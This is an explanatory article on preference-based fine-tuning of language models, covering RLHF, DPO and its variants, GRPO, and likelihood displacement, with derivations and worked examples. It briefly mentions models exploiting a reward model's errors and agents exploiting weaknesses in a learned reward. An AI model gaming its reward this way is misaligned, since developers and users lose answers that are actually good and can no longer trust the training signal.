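# Preference-based fine-tuning of language models for reasoning quality and factual correctness

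## What separates preference training from training on likelihood or accuracy?

Preference-based fine-tuning adjusts a language model after its main training. A developer collects preference pairs, which are pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a judge labels the better answer in each pair "chosen" and the other "rejected". Training then shifts the model towards answers like the chosen ones and away from answers like the rejected ones. Developers first used the technique on language models to improve summaries and instruction following. Researchers have since applied it to two narrower goals, sound reasoning and factual correctness, for which the judge is often a fact-checking program, an answer key or another language model rather than a person.

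A language model is, mathematically, a probability distribution over text. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), then to the token after that, and so on. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product of these:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A language model produces an answer by sampling from a probability distribution over possible answers. Because the probabilities sum to one, fine-tuning can make some answers more likely only by making others less likely. Training methods differ in the evidence used to determine which answers should become more likely. Likelihood training uses a reference text to predict, accuracy training uses a final answer that a program can check, and preference training uses a judge's ranking.

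### Likelihood: predicting a reference text

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) both adjust the model to raise the log-likelihood of a reference text, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the text. Pretraining is the long first stage and uses web pages and books. SFT then trains the model to imitate example answers token by token.

Perplexity is the same quantity on a friendlier scale. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines it as the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token:

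$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

A model that assigns a probability of one quarter to every token of a text has a perplexity of 4 on that text, the same as if it picked each token at random from four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. Perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so comparisons between models with different vocabularies need care.

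Perplexity is a serious measure of what a model has absorbed, but it leaves a good deal out. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed it as a common yardstick for AI developers in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and published some of OpenAI's own measurements. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), Ivanov estimated that when the base model's perplexity stays fixed, reasoning models with public weights improve on a general capability index about half as fast as the best such models improve overall (52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%). Much of the recent progress has therefore come from something other than better prediction, and later training is the obvious candidate.

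Likelihood measures any departure from a reference text, whether or not it is a mistake in fact or reasoning. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the objective does not distinguish between making up a fact and choosing a different synonym. The objective also trains the model to imitate every human-written example in the data, including the bad ones.

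*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) illustrates how likelihood and accuracy can diverge, using the question of where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born, which is Paris. A model that almost always continues with "idk, probably Paris?" is nearly always right, but it incurs a huge loss whenever the training text words the answer differently. A model that spreads its probability over many phrasings and many places, even Antarctica, does better because it gives at least some probability to whatever the training text contains. As an invented example, if the training text reads "In Paris, France" and the first model gives that wording a probability of one in a million, its loss is 13.8 (the negative natural logarithm of the probability). If the second model spreads its probability evenly over a hundred continuations, including that one, it gives the wording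 a probability of one in a hundred, and its loss is only 4.6 even if forty of the continuations name the wrong place and it is therefore wrong 40% of the time.

Better prediction would only partly cure this failure, which Tian and colleagues tie to models that underfit their training data or are asked questions the data does not answer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A perfect predictor of human text would repeat the misconception in half of its answers about it. Developers want the model to have information about the misconception without stating it as true, and training on likelihood does not teach the model to make that distinction.

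Likelihood and judged quality can also move in opposite directions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran SFT on GPT-3 for 16 passes over the data. The model's loss on held-out examples showed overfitting after one pass, but further passes still raised human labellers' ratings of its answers, so using likelihood alone to decide when to stop would have ended training too early.

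### Accuracy: checking the final answer

When a program can check the answer to a question, the developer can do without reference text, let the model write any response, and then check the final answer. *Tulu 3* (2024) gave this approach its current name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, receives scores for them, and shifts towards the answers that scored well. A verifiable reward is a fixed positive number when the program confirms the answer and zero otherwise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual applications as mathematics, code with unit tests, formal proofs, games, and factual questions that can be checked against a database.

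Checking answers takes more work than it sounds. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a tool called Math-Verify to count 2/4, 0.5 and 1/2 as the same answer. They also removed questions that asked for a proof, which can't be graded by matching answers, and multiple-choice questions, where a model can get the reward by guessing.

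Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is the best-known algorithm for this kind of training. For each question the model samples a group of answers. Each answer receives a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm compares that reward with the rest of the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The result, called the advantage, is positive for answers that score above the group average and negative for those below it. The algorithm raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for every token in answers with a negative one, with a cap on how far a single update can go. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older algorithm on which GRPO is based, needs an additional network to estimate how much reward to expect, whereas GRPO uses the group average. *Reinforcement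 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that this saves the memory the extra network would occupy but requires sampling many more answers per question. DeepSeekMath sampled 64 per question. Its 7-billion-parameter model rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark, both of which are scored on final answers.

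If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, the formula gives each one an advantage of zero, and the model learns nothing from that question.

### Preference: ranking one answer above another

Most of what people want from a model has no single reference text or checkable answer, but a person can still compare two responses, such as two biographies, and pick the better one. Preference training starts from these choices.

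The classic version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer begins with a model that has been through SFT, samples several answers to each prompt and has people rank them. The developer then trains a reward model, usually a copy of the language model altered to output a single score, to predict those rankings. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that the probability of a judge choosing answer $y_w$ over answer $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

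$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a lead of 2 gives the higher-scoring answer about an 88% chance. As with chess ratings, which work on the same principle, only differences between scores matter. A high score therefore shows that an answer would probably be preferred to the alternatives, but not that it is good.

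In the last stage, reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Left unchecked, this goes wrong: the model drifts into odd text that exploits the reward model's errors. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model. The quantity to maximise becomes

$$r(x, y) - \beta \big[ \log p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \big]$$

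where $p_{\text{new}}$ is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the reference model gives it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the term. It keeps the model from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to the sort on which the reward model trained.

Preference training was used on simulated robots and Atari games before it was used on language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, and fitted a reward function to their choices. About an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task with no obvious reward formula. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues applied the idea to summaries of Reddit posts. Human judges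 preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger trained only by imitation. Ouyang and colleagues extended the method to general instructions in 2022 with InstructGPT. Their labellers preferred answers from its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks where all the information should have come from a supplied text, they found invented information in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's. The pipeline was cumbersome, however, with four models in memory at once by the count of Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues cut that to two with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

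### The judge, the algorithm and the timing

The choice between DPO and GRPO does not determine whether a model learns from preferences or from checked answers. In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO used rewards from a learned reward model, while the DPO runs used pairs labelled by a rule. Lanchantin and colleagues used the same Math-Verify results for both algorithms. For GRPO, they converted the results into rewards of 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones. For DPO, they drew the chosen answer at random from the correct ones and the rejected answer at random from the incorrect ones. A gain from DPO in mathematics may therefore come from pairs built with an answer key, without any judgement of the reasoning.

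*DeepSeekMath* shows that SFT, DPO and GRPO all adjust the log-probabilities of tokens, scaled by a coefficient. In SFT the coefficient is always 1, so it only trains the model to make its examples more likely. DPO and GRPO also use negative coefficients, which can directly lower the probability of a bad answer.

When to collect the answers is a separate choice. Offline training uses answers collected beforehand, as DPO did in its original form. Online training keeps sampling new answers from the model as it changes. Lanchantin and colleagues compared refreshing the model that generates the answers after every update (fully online), after every 10 or 100 updates (semi-online), and never (offline). In their mathematics experiments, offline DPO did clearly worse than online and semi-online DPO, which did about as well as GRPO. When comparisons find GRPO better than DPO, the difference may therefore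 come from how recently the answers were sampled. Christiano and colleagues saw a related effect in 2017, when collecting comparisons online stopped their agents from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

### Sound reasoning and correct facts

Reasoning is sound, in the loose sense common in machine learning, when each step follows from the question and the steps before it. (Logicians call this validity, and reserve "sound" for valid arguments with true premises.) An answer is factually correct when its claims about the world are true. An answer can have either quality without the other. Suppose a model writes that Australia's parliament sits in the capital, that the capital is Sydney, and that parliament therefore sits in Sydney. The reasoning is sound in the loose sense, but the answer is factually wrong because the capital is Canberra.

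Models also reach correct answers through wrong reasoning. *ContextRL* (2026) includes a physics question about pairs of magnets in which the model chose the correct option after saying that two south poles facing each other attract. The response would have received full reward if only its final answer had been checked.

An invented problem shows how the three signals apply to such cases. A shop buys 12 boxes of 8 pens each and returns 6 pens. How many pens does it have left?

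| Solution | Working | Reference text is A | Answer check | Judge who reads the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 × 8 = 96; 96 − 6 = 90 | Exact match | 1 | Best |
| B | 12 × 8 = 98; 98 − 6 = 90 | Two numbers differ | 1 | Below A |
| C | 12 × 8 = 96; 96 − 6 = 80 | One number differs | 0 | Below A |

SFT on Solution A raises the probability of exactly that text, and B and C play no part in the loss. C resembles A more closely than B does, even though C gets the answer wrong and B gets it right. A correct solution that worked out 10 × 8 and then added 16 would resemble A less than either. If B had been the training example, SFT would have taught the model 12 × 8 = 98 in the same way.

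The answer check rewards A and B equally. If the three solutions formed one GRPO group, the rewards 1, 1 and 0 would give advantages of about +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41. Each token shares the advantage of its whole answer, so training would reinforce the false line 12 × 8 = 98 in B and suppress the true line 12 × 8 = 96 in C. This matters less over many samples. Errors rarely cancel, so 96 will appear in far more right answers than wrong ones, and training will reinforce it on average. The problem is worse for yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, which are much easier than arithmetic to get right by accident.

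It is harder to determine how often models reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) covers 10,734 reasoning traces (the written steps before a final answer) from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Depending on the model, 50% to 69% of correct answers came with flawed reasoning, defined as a score below 0.8 on a measure called RIS. The share was 55% on grade-school mathematics and 68% on HotpotQA, where questions require combining several facts. This difference between tasks is more informative than the exact figures, which depend on the cut-off. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), GPT-4o found derivation and arithmetic errors in the working of a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on final answers alone. That result comes from one very small model and one automated judge, but it is consistent with the idea that training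 on final answers can leave flawed reasoning uncorrected.

The argument for using preferences to improve reasoning is that a judge who reads the steps can rank A above B, even though both reach the right answer. Checking the answer or comparing the text with a reference can't be relied on to do this. The argument depends entirely on the judge, since one who skips to the last line will call A and B a tie. A ranking also contains no absolute standard, so if B and C are the only two solutions on offer, training will still move the model towards one of them. A teacher marking for method would prefer C because it has one slip and B has two, while a shopkeeper who wants to know how many pens are left would prefer B because its answer is right. Both preferences are defensible, but they train the model in opposite directions.

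## How does Direct Preference Optimization work?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) has the same goal as RLHF, but Rafailov and colleagues showed that a developer can pursue it in one stage instead of two. For any reward, a known formula gives the language model that best meets the goal. Solving that formula for the reward expresses the reward in terms of the probabilities of two language models. A developer can therefore fit the language model directly to the judges' choices, with the same kind of loss that RLHF uses for its reward model.

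### From a judge's choices to a loss

The derivation starts with the Bradley-Terry model, in which a judge picks $y_w$ over $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. The difference between the two rewards equals the natural logarithm of the odds, so an answer that wins 75% of the time, at odds of 3 to 1, has a reward 1.10 higher than its rival's. Nobody can observe the rewards, so the developer looks for the ones that would have made the recorded choices most probable, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ averaged over the preference pairs.

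The other ingredient is RLHF's goal for the language model, which is the reward minus a penalty of $\beta \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, averaged over the answers that the model writes. The average of the log-ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The model that best meets the goal is

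$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best model, $p^*$, gives each answer the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, then divided by a normalising term $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. This model is optimal because the goal can be rewritten as $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $p_{\text{new}}$ and $p^*$. Training does not affect the first term, and the KL divergence is smallest when the two models are the same.

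A smaller $\beta$ weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so the best model moves further from it. Suppose the reference model gives a good answer a probability of 20% and a bad one 80%, and the good answer's reward is higher by 1. The best model then gives the good answer a probability of 40% if $\beta$ is 1, 65% if $\beta$ is 0.5, and 99.98% if $\beta$ is 0.1.

The formula is hard to use as it stands, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ different answers of only 20 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving for the reward instead:

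$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so the same $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards, and subtraction removes it. What remains is the probability of the judge's choice, written in terms of language models alone. The last step is to put the model in training in place of the unknown $p^*$ and look for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. For a single pair, the DPO loss is

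$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

The quantity inside the large brackets is the margin. It measures how much more the chosen answer's log-probability has increased, relative to the reference model, than the rejected answer's has.

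Dropping $Z(x)$ loses no information needed to find the best model. If every answer to a prompt earned ten extra points, judges would make the same choices and the best model would stay the same, so nobody could infer the ten points from the preference data. Rafailov and colleagues proved that DPO can represent every reward consistent with the Bradley-Terry model, up to a constant added for each prompt.

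Training needs four log-probabilities for each pair of answers, one for each answer under the model being trained and one for each under the reference model. The model does not have to generate any text during training. The reference is normally the SFT model that produced the answers. When that model wasn't available, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on the chosen answers and used it as the reference, which reduced the mismatch between the reference and the data. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues found in *KTO* (2024) that models trained with DPO but no SFT tended to ramble and make up entire conversations.

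### The effect of one update

The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which each training step moves the model. Writing $m$ for the margin, it is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\, \big[ \nabla \log p_{\text{new}}(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log p_{\text{new}}(y_l \mid x) \big]$$

Training moves against the gradient, so the first term in the square brackets pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the second pushes the rejected answer's probability down. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ scales both pushes. It starts at 0.5, when the margin is zero, then rises to 0.88 for a pair whose margin has fallen to −2 and drops to 0.12 for a pair whose margin has reached 2. The update therefore gives much more weight to pairs on which the model has moved the wrong way than to pairs it has already learned.

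This weighting appears to be important. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, a cruder method that raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one without the weight. When summarizing Reddit posts, the resulting model degenerated into repeating the word "when". A drawback of the weighting is that a mislabeled pair tends to have a low margin, so it keeps a high weight for as long as the rest of the data pushes the model toward the opposite preference.

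Here is the arithmetic for one pair with $\beta = 0.1$. The reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected answer −38, so it starts out favouring the wrong one. (Numbers this low are normal, because they are sums over tokens. For a 40-token answer, −40 works out at about 37% per token.)

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Margin | Loss | Weight $\sigma(-m)$ |
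|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | −40 | −38 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Outcome 1 | −38 | −44 | 0.8 | 0.371 | 0.31 |
| Outcome 2 | −45 | −53 | 1.0 | 0.313 | 0.27 |

At the start, the model is identical to the reference, so the margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. In Outcome 1, the result a developer would hope for, the chosen answer has gained 2 and the rejected answer has lost 6. Multiplying the difference of 8 by $\beta$ gives a margin of 0.8.

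In Outcome 2, the chosen answer's log-probability has fallen by 5 and the rejected answer's by 15. The difference is now 10 and the loss is lower than in Outcome 1, although the chosen answer has become about 148 times less likely ($e^5$). The gradient does act to raise the chosen answer's probability, but the same parameters produce both answers, so lowering the rejected answer's probability can also lower the chosen one's, an effect researchers call likelihood displacement. Nothing in the loss prevents this, because the loss depends only on how the ratio between the two answers' probabilities has changed. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore warn in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that success by DPO's own measure does not establish that a model's answers have improved.

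A larger $\beta$ lets the model fit the same preference while staying closer to the reference, as the penalty in the original objective would suggest. To reach a margin of 2, the gap between the two log-probabilities has to widen by 20 if $\beta$ is 0.1, but by only 4 if $\beta$ is 0.5. However, $\beta$ also multiplies the gradient, so a larger value makes the early updates stronger. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP2DPO*, describe a large $\beta$ as enforcing the label more strongly, which is right about the early updates but misleading about the final model. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries.

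### What the loss leaves out

The first tests of DPO measured how well its outputs matched preferences, not whether they were true. In one, a classifier labelled film-review text by how positive it was, and DPO produced more positive text than PPO-based RLHF at the same distance from the reference model. In another, the training labels were human choices between summaries. With GPT-4 as the judge, the DPO model's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. Human judges comparing the two methods directly chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time.

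One of the printed examples shows that a judge can prefer an answer containing a false claim. Asked for help with an essay on the civil rights movement, the DPO model wrongly described African Americans as the dominant racial group in the United States at the time. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred this answer to the dataset's human-approved reply because it contained more detail. The verdict was used for evaluation, but if it had been a training label, DPO would have reinforced the false sentence along with the rest of the answer.

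The DPO loss does not account for why one answer was preferred. In one pair, the chosen answer might name Canberra as Australia's capital and the rejected answer Sydney. In another, both answers might be correct, with the judge preferring the tone of one. If the log-probabilities match, the two pairs have the same loss and the same weight. The loss also does not distinguish a narrow preference from an overwhelming one, because the label records only which answer was chosen.

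When both answers in a preference pair are wrong, DPO does not directly raise the probability of the correct answer, because the loss uses only those two answers. For example, if a judge prefers Melbourne to Sydney as the capital of Australia, the loss includes no term for Canberra.

A preference label also doesn't show which part of an answer is wrong. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so when a judge rejects a ten-sentence biography for one wrong date, the update pushes against the nine true sentences as well. Xiao and colleagues count this among DPO's main weaknesses for long chains of reasoning, and step-level versions of the loss are designed to fix it. The update is also better targeted when the two answers are word for word the same up to the error than when they are written independently. The shared opening contributes equally to both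 log-probabilities and cancels out of the margin, so the update acts only from the point where the answers differ.

He et al. tried to restore some of the missing information by having three language models label 59,960 preference pairs. The models classified the main difference in each pair as a matter of safety, factuality, instruction following, reasoning, helpfulness or style, and rated the size of the difference and their confidence in the label. Each pair then received its own $\beta$, from 0.03 for small or doubtful differences to 0.3 for large and clear ones. The category does not enter the formula for $\beta$, so a factual error gets a larger $\beta$ only if the annotating models rate it as a bigger difference. Compared with ordinary DPO with a tuned $\beta$, the method improved length-adjusted results on AlpacaEval 2.0 for two of four models. AlpacaEval relies on a language model's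 overall preferences, so these results don't establish that the trained models made fewer factual errors.

### Does one score fit all the choices?

The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a single score, which strictly limits the preferences it can represent. If judges prefer answer A to B 75% of the time and B to C 75% of the time, each preference has log-odds of 1.10. Under the model, these add up to 2.20 for A against C, which means a preference of 90%. If the judges actually prefer A to C 75% of the time, their ordering is still consistent, but no set of scores can reproduce all three percentages.

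Wills and colleagues measure this by adding up the log-odds around the triangle, from A to B to C and back to A. They call the sum the curl, and in the example it is 1.10. The curl is zero for every triangle exactly when a single score fits the preferences. They prove that a larger model can't remove the error that results from a nonzero curl, because the error comes from the form of the loss.

The condition fails most obviously when judges care about different things. Suppose a judge of accuracy ranks three answers A, B, C, a judge of logic ranks them B, C, A, and a judge of brevity ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The scores that best fit these votes are equal, so DPO's best solution leaves the relative probabilities of the three answers unchanged, even though every judge had a clear preference.

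Cyclic preferences are a reason to label pairs by one criterion at a time. If the only criterion is whether an answer is true, true answers beat false ones and there are no cycles. But *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland et al., 2024) identifies a different problem with such one-sided labels. If one answer always beats another, the Bradley-Terry model can only fit this with an infinite difference in reward. The best model then gives the losing answer zero probability whatever the value of $\beta$, so the penalty for leaving the reference model no longer restrains the result.

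Small samples have the same effect. If 80% of judges would prefer the first answer, a sample of three judges would choose it unanimously about half the time. With a single label per pair, every preference looks unanimous. According to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, RLHF suffers less because reward models in practice underfit and never reach the infinite scores needed to fit such data exactly. DPO lacks this accidental protection because it has no separate reward model, although developers can still stop training early. They can also change the penalty. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that a version of DPO with a chi-squared divergence in place of the KL divergence is provably robust to this kind of over-optimisation, unlike standard DPO.

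In factual training, driving a false answer's probability to zero would be a success if the label were certain and the update changed nothing else. However, the label may be wrong, and increasing the margin also changes other parts of the model.

### Do the pairs cover what the model will say?

DPO's equivalence to RLHF also assumes that the preference pairs cover the answers the model might give. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) shows what can happen when they don't, using a case with three possible answers in which judges compare only the first two. The loss, here from a DPO variant called IPO, fixes the ratio between those two answers but lets the third take almost any share of the probability. A model can therefore reach the lowest possible loss and still drift without limit from the reference model. RLHF would penalize this drift because its penalty applies to whatever the model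 actually writes, whereas DPO uses the reference model only on the answers in the dataset.

How much this matters in practice is less clear. Xiao and colleagues conclude from later research that DPO performs worse than RLHF on prompts unlike its training data. Rafailov and colleagues had found the opposite in a small test. When models trained on Reddit posts summarised news articles, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to the reference ones 36% of the time, against 26% for PPO. One test can't settle the matter, but it suggests that the weakness depends on the task and on how well RLHF was set up.

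### What if the reference model starts out wrong?

DPO adjusts the reference model's existing preference between two answers, so it can weaken a preference for the rejected answer without reversing it. If training moves the earlier pair from −40 and −38 to −39.5 and −38.5, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.644, yet the rejected answer is still 2.7 times more likely than the chosen one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, point out that models can get stuck preferring the rejected answer because the training signal weakens as the margin grows. If the reference model favours the rejected answer by 30 in log-probability and $\beta$ is 0.1, the weight on the pair falls from 0.5 to about 0.05 by the time the two answers are equally likely.

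Disagreement among judges makes this worse. Suppose 60% of them prefer answer A and 40% prefer B. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the best DPO model multiplies the ratio of A to B by $(0.6/0.4)^{10}$, or about 58. If the reference model made B a hundred times more likely than A, B remains more likely. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved the general version of this result, in which the best DPO model more often gives the answer that only a minority of judges preferred. This could plausibly happen with a popular misconception, which may appear far more often than the truth in the reference model's training data.

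DPO's derivation holds whichever answer the reference model favours, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirm that DPO and RLHF have the same best solution when the Bradley-Terry model fits. This contradicts the stronger conclusion that Yang and colleagues draw, that the two methods pursue different objectives whenever the reference model is too far wrong. By their own account, the best RLHF model would also favour the rejected answer. Their objection therefore applies to the goal both methods share, which balances the judges' preferences against closeness to a reference model that may be wrong. They propose adding a constraint that the trained model must favour the chosen answer over the rejected one.

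### Variants of the loss

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, gives the margin a target so that it can't grow for ever. In the form set out in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left( \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau} \right)^2$$

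where $\tau$ plays the part of $\beta$. With $\tau$ at 0.1 the gap should widen by exactly 5, so both outcomes in the worked example overshoot, and Outcome 2 scores no better than an untrained model. IPO doesn't prevent likelihood displacement, however: moving the answers to −45 and −48 would hit the target exactly.

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), from Ethayarajh and colleagues, trains on single answers marked desirable or undesirable instead of pairs. It largely ignores answers whose probability has already moved very far in either direction, which limits the damage from wrong labels but can also discard hard examples worth learning. Replacing DPO with KTO when training on UltraFeedback, a dataset whose judgements came from a language model, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on grade-school mathematics from 40.0% to 53.5%, measured against an answer key. Ethayarajh and colleagues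 still expect DPO to do better when the preferences are consistent and contain little noise.

SimPO removes the reference model, as *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) notes in a review of these methods. This saves memory and makes the loss depend on the trained model's own probabilities, so an answer can no longer benefit from a bad reference. It also removes the constraint that kept the trained model close to the reference. When Ethayarajh and colleagues removed the reference model from KTO, the mathematics score fell from 53.5% to 47.5%, which was still above DPO's.

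## What happens to the probability of good answers during training?

DPO often makes the chosen answers less likely, even as it trains a model to prefer them to the rejected ones. The loss allows this because it depends only on the ratio between the two likelihoods. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement and defines it as a drop in both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen answers in the dataset during training.

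*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) follows the effect in GPT-2 Medium, a small and old model, on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human choices between chatbot replies:

| Passes over the data | Chosen answers, average log-probability | Rejected answers, average log-probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

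Developers normally make only a few passes, so changes this large are unusual, but it is not unusual for the probability to fall. The fall can also start late. In *ACPO* (2026), which covers models that handle both images and text, the probability of the chosen answers rose briefly under DPO and then fell steadily.

Other answers gain whatever probability the two answers in the pair lose. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if the answers that gain are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. For example, if the chosen answer names Canberra as Australia's capital, a shift towards another sentence naming Canberra is benign, while a shift towards one naming Sydney is catastrophic.

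### How training on "No" can produce "Yes"

Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on models that were too small, on the interaction of many examples or tokens, or on the SFT stage before DPO. Razin and colleagues showed that it can happen without any of these. They gave a model a statement, asked whether it agreed, and trained it with DPO on that single prompt, with one token as the chosen answer and another as the rejected answer. They assigned the labels themselves, without a judge. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

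| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Tokens with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 96% to 27% | None notable |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 85% to 1% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 99% to 77% | None notable |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 65% to 44% | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 99% to 3% | None notable |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 98% to 39% | Maybe, No, Never |

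When the two answers were opposites, the probability went mostly to other spellings of the chosen one, such as lowercase "yes". When they were near-synonyms, it often went to their opposite. The same happened in models without prior SFT, and with IPO in place of DPO.

The explanation lies in how a model scores tokens. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called a hidden vector, and scores each token by taking the inner product of this vector and one stored for that token. DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, the subtraction cancels much of the negative meaning they share, and the resulting direction may be closer to "Yes" than to "No".

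Here is an invented example with vectors of two numbers. Let "No" be (2, 1), "Never" (3, 0) and "Yes" (−2, 1). The direction of training is "No" minus "Never", which is (−1, 1). One step in that direction changes the score of "No" by −1, "Never" by −3 and "Yes" by +3. If the model began with probabilities of 85%, 5% and 10%, it ends with about 13%, 0.1% and 86%. "No" was 17 times as likely as "Never" and is now about 126 times as likely, so the loss has improved a great deal, but the model now says "Yes". (Real training also changes the token vectors, which helps the chosen token.)

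For longer answers, the hidden vectors along the way matter too. Razin and colleagues measure the similarity of a pair with the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's hidden vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected answers. A higher score means that the model represents the two answers more similarly. To test it, they sorted two preference datasets by CHES, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained a model on each group. On UltraFeedback, the higher the score, the more the chosen answers lost, and in the lowest-scoring groups they gained. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement.

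That last result matters when building preference pairs to correct a single error. If two solutions are identical up to the mistake, DPO's update targets that mistake, but the model may also represent the two solutions similarly. Counting shared words won't identify which pairs are risky.

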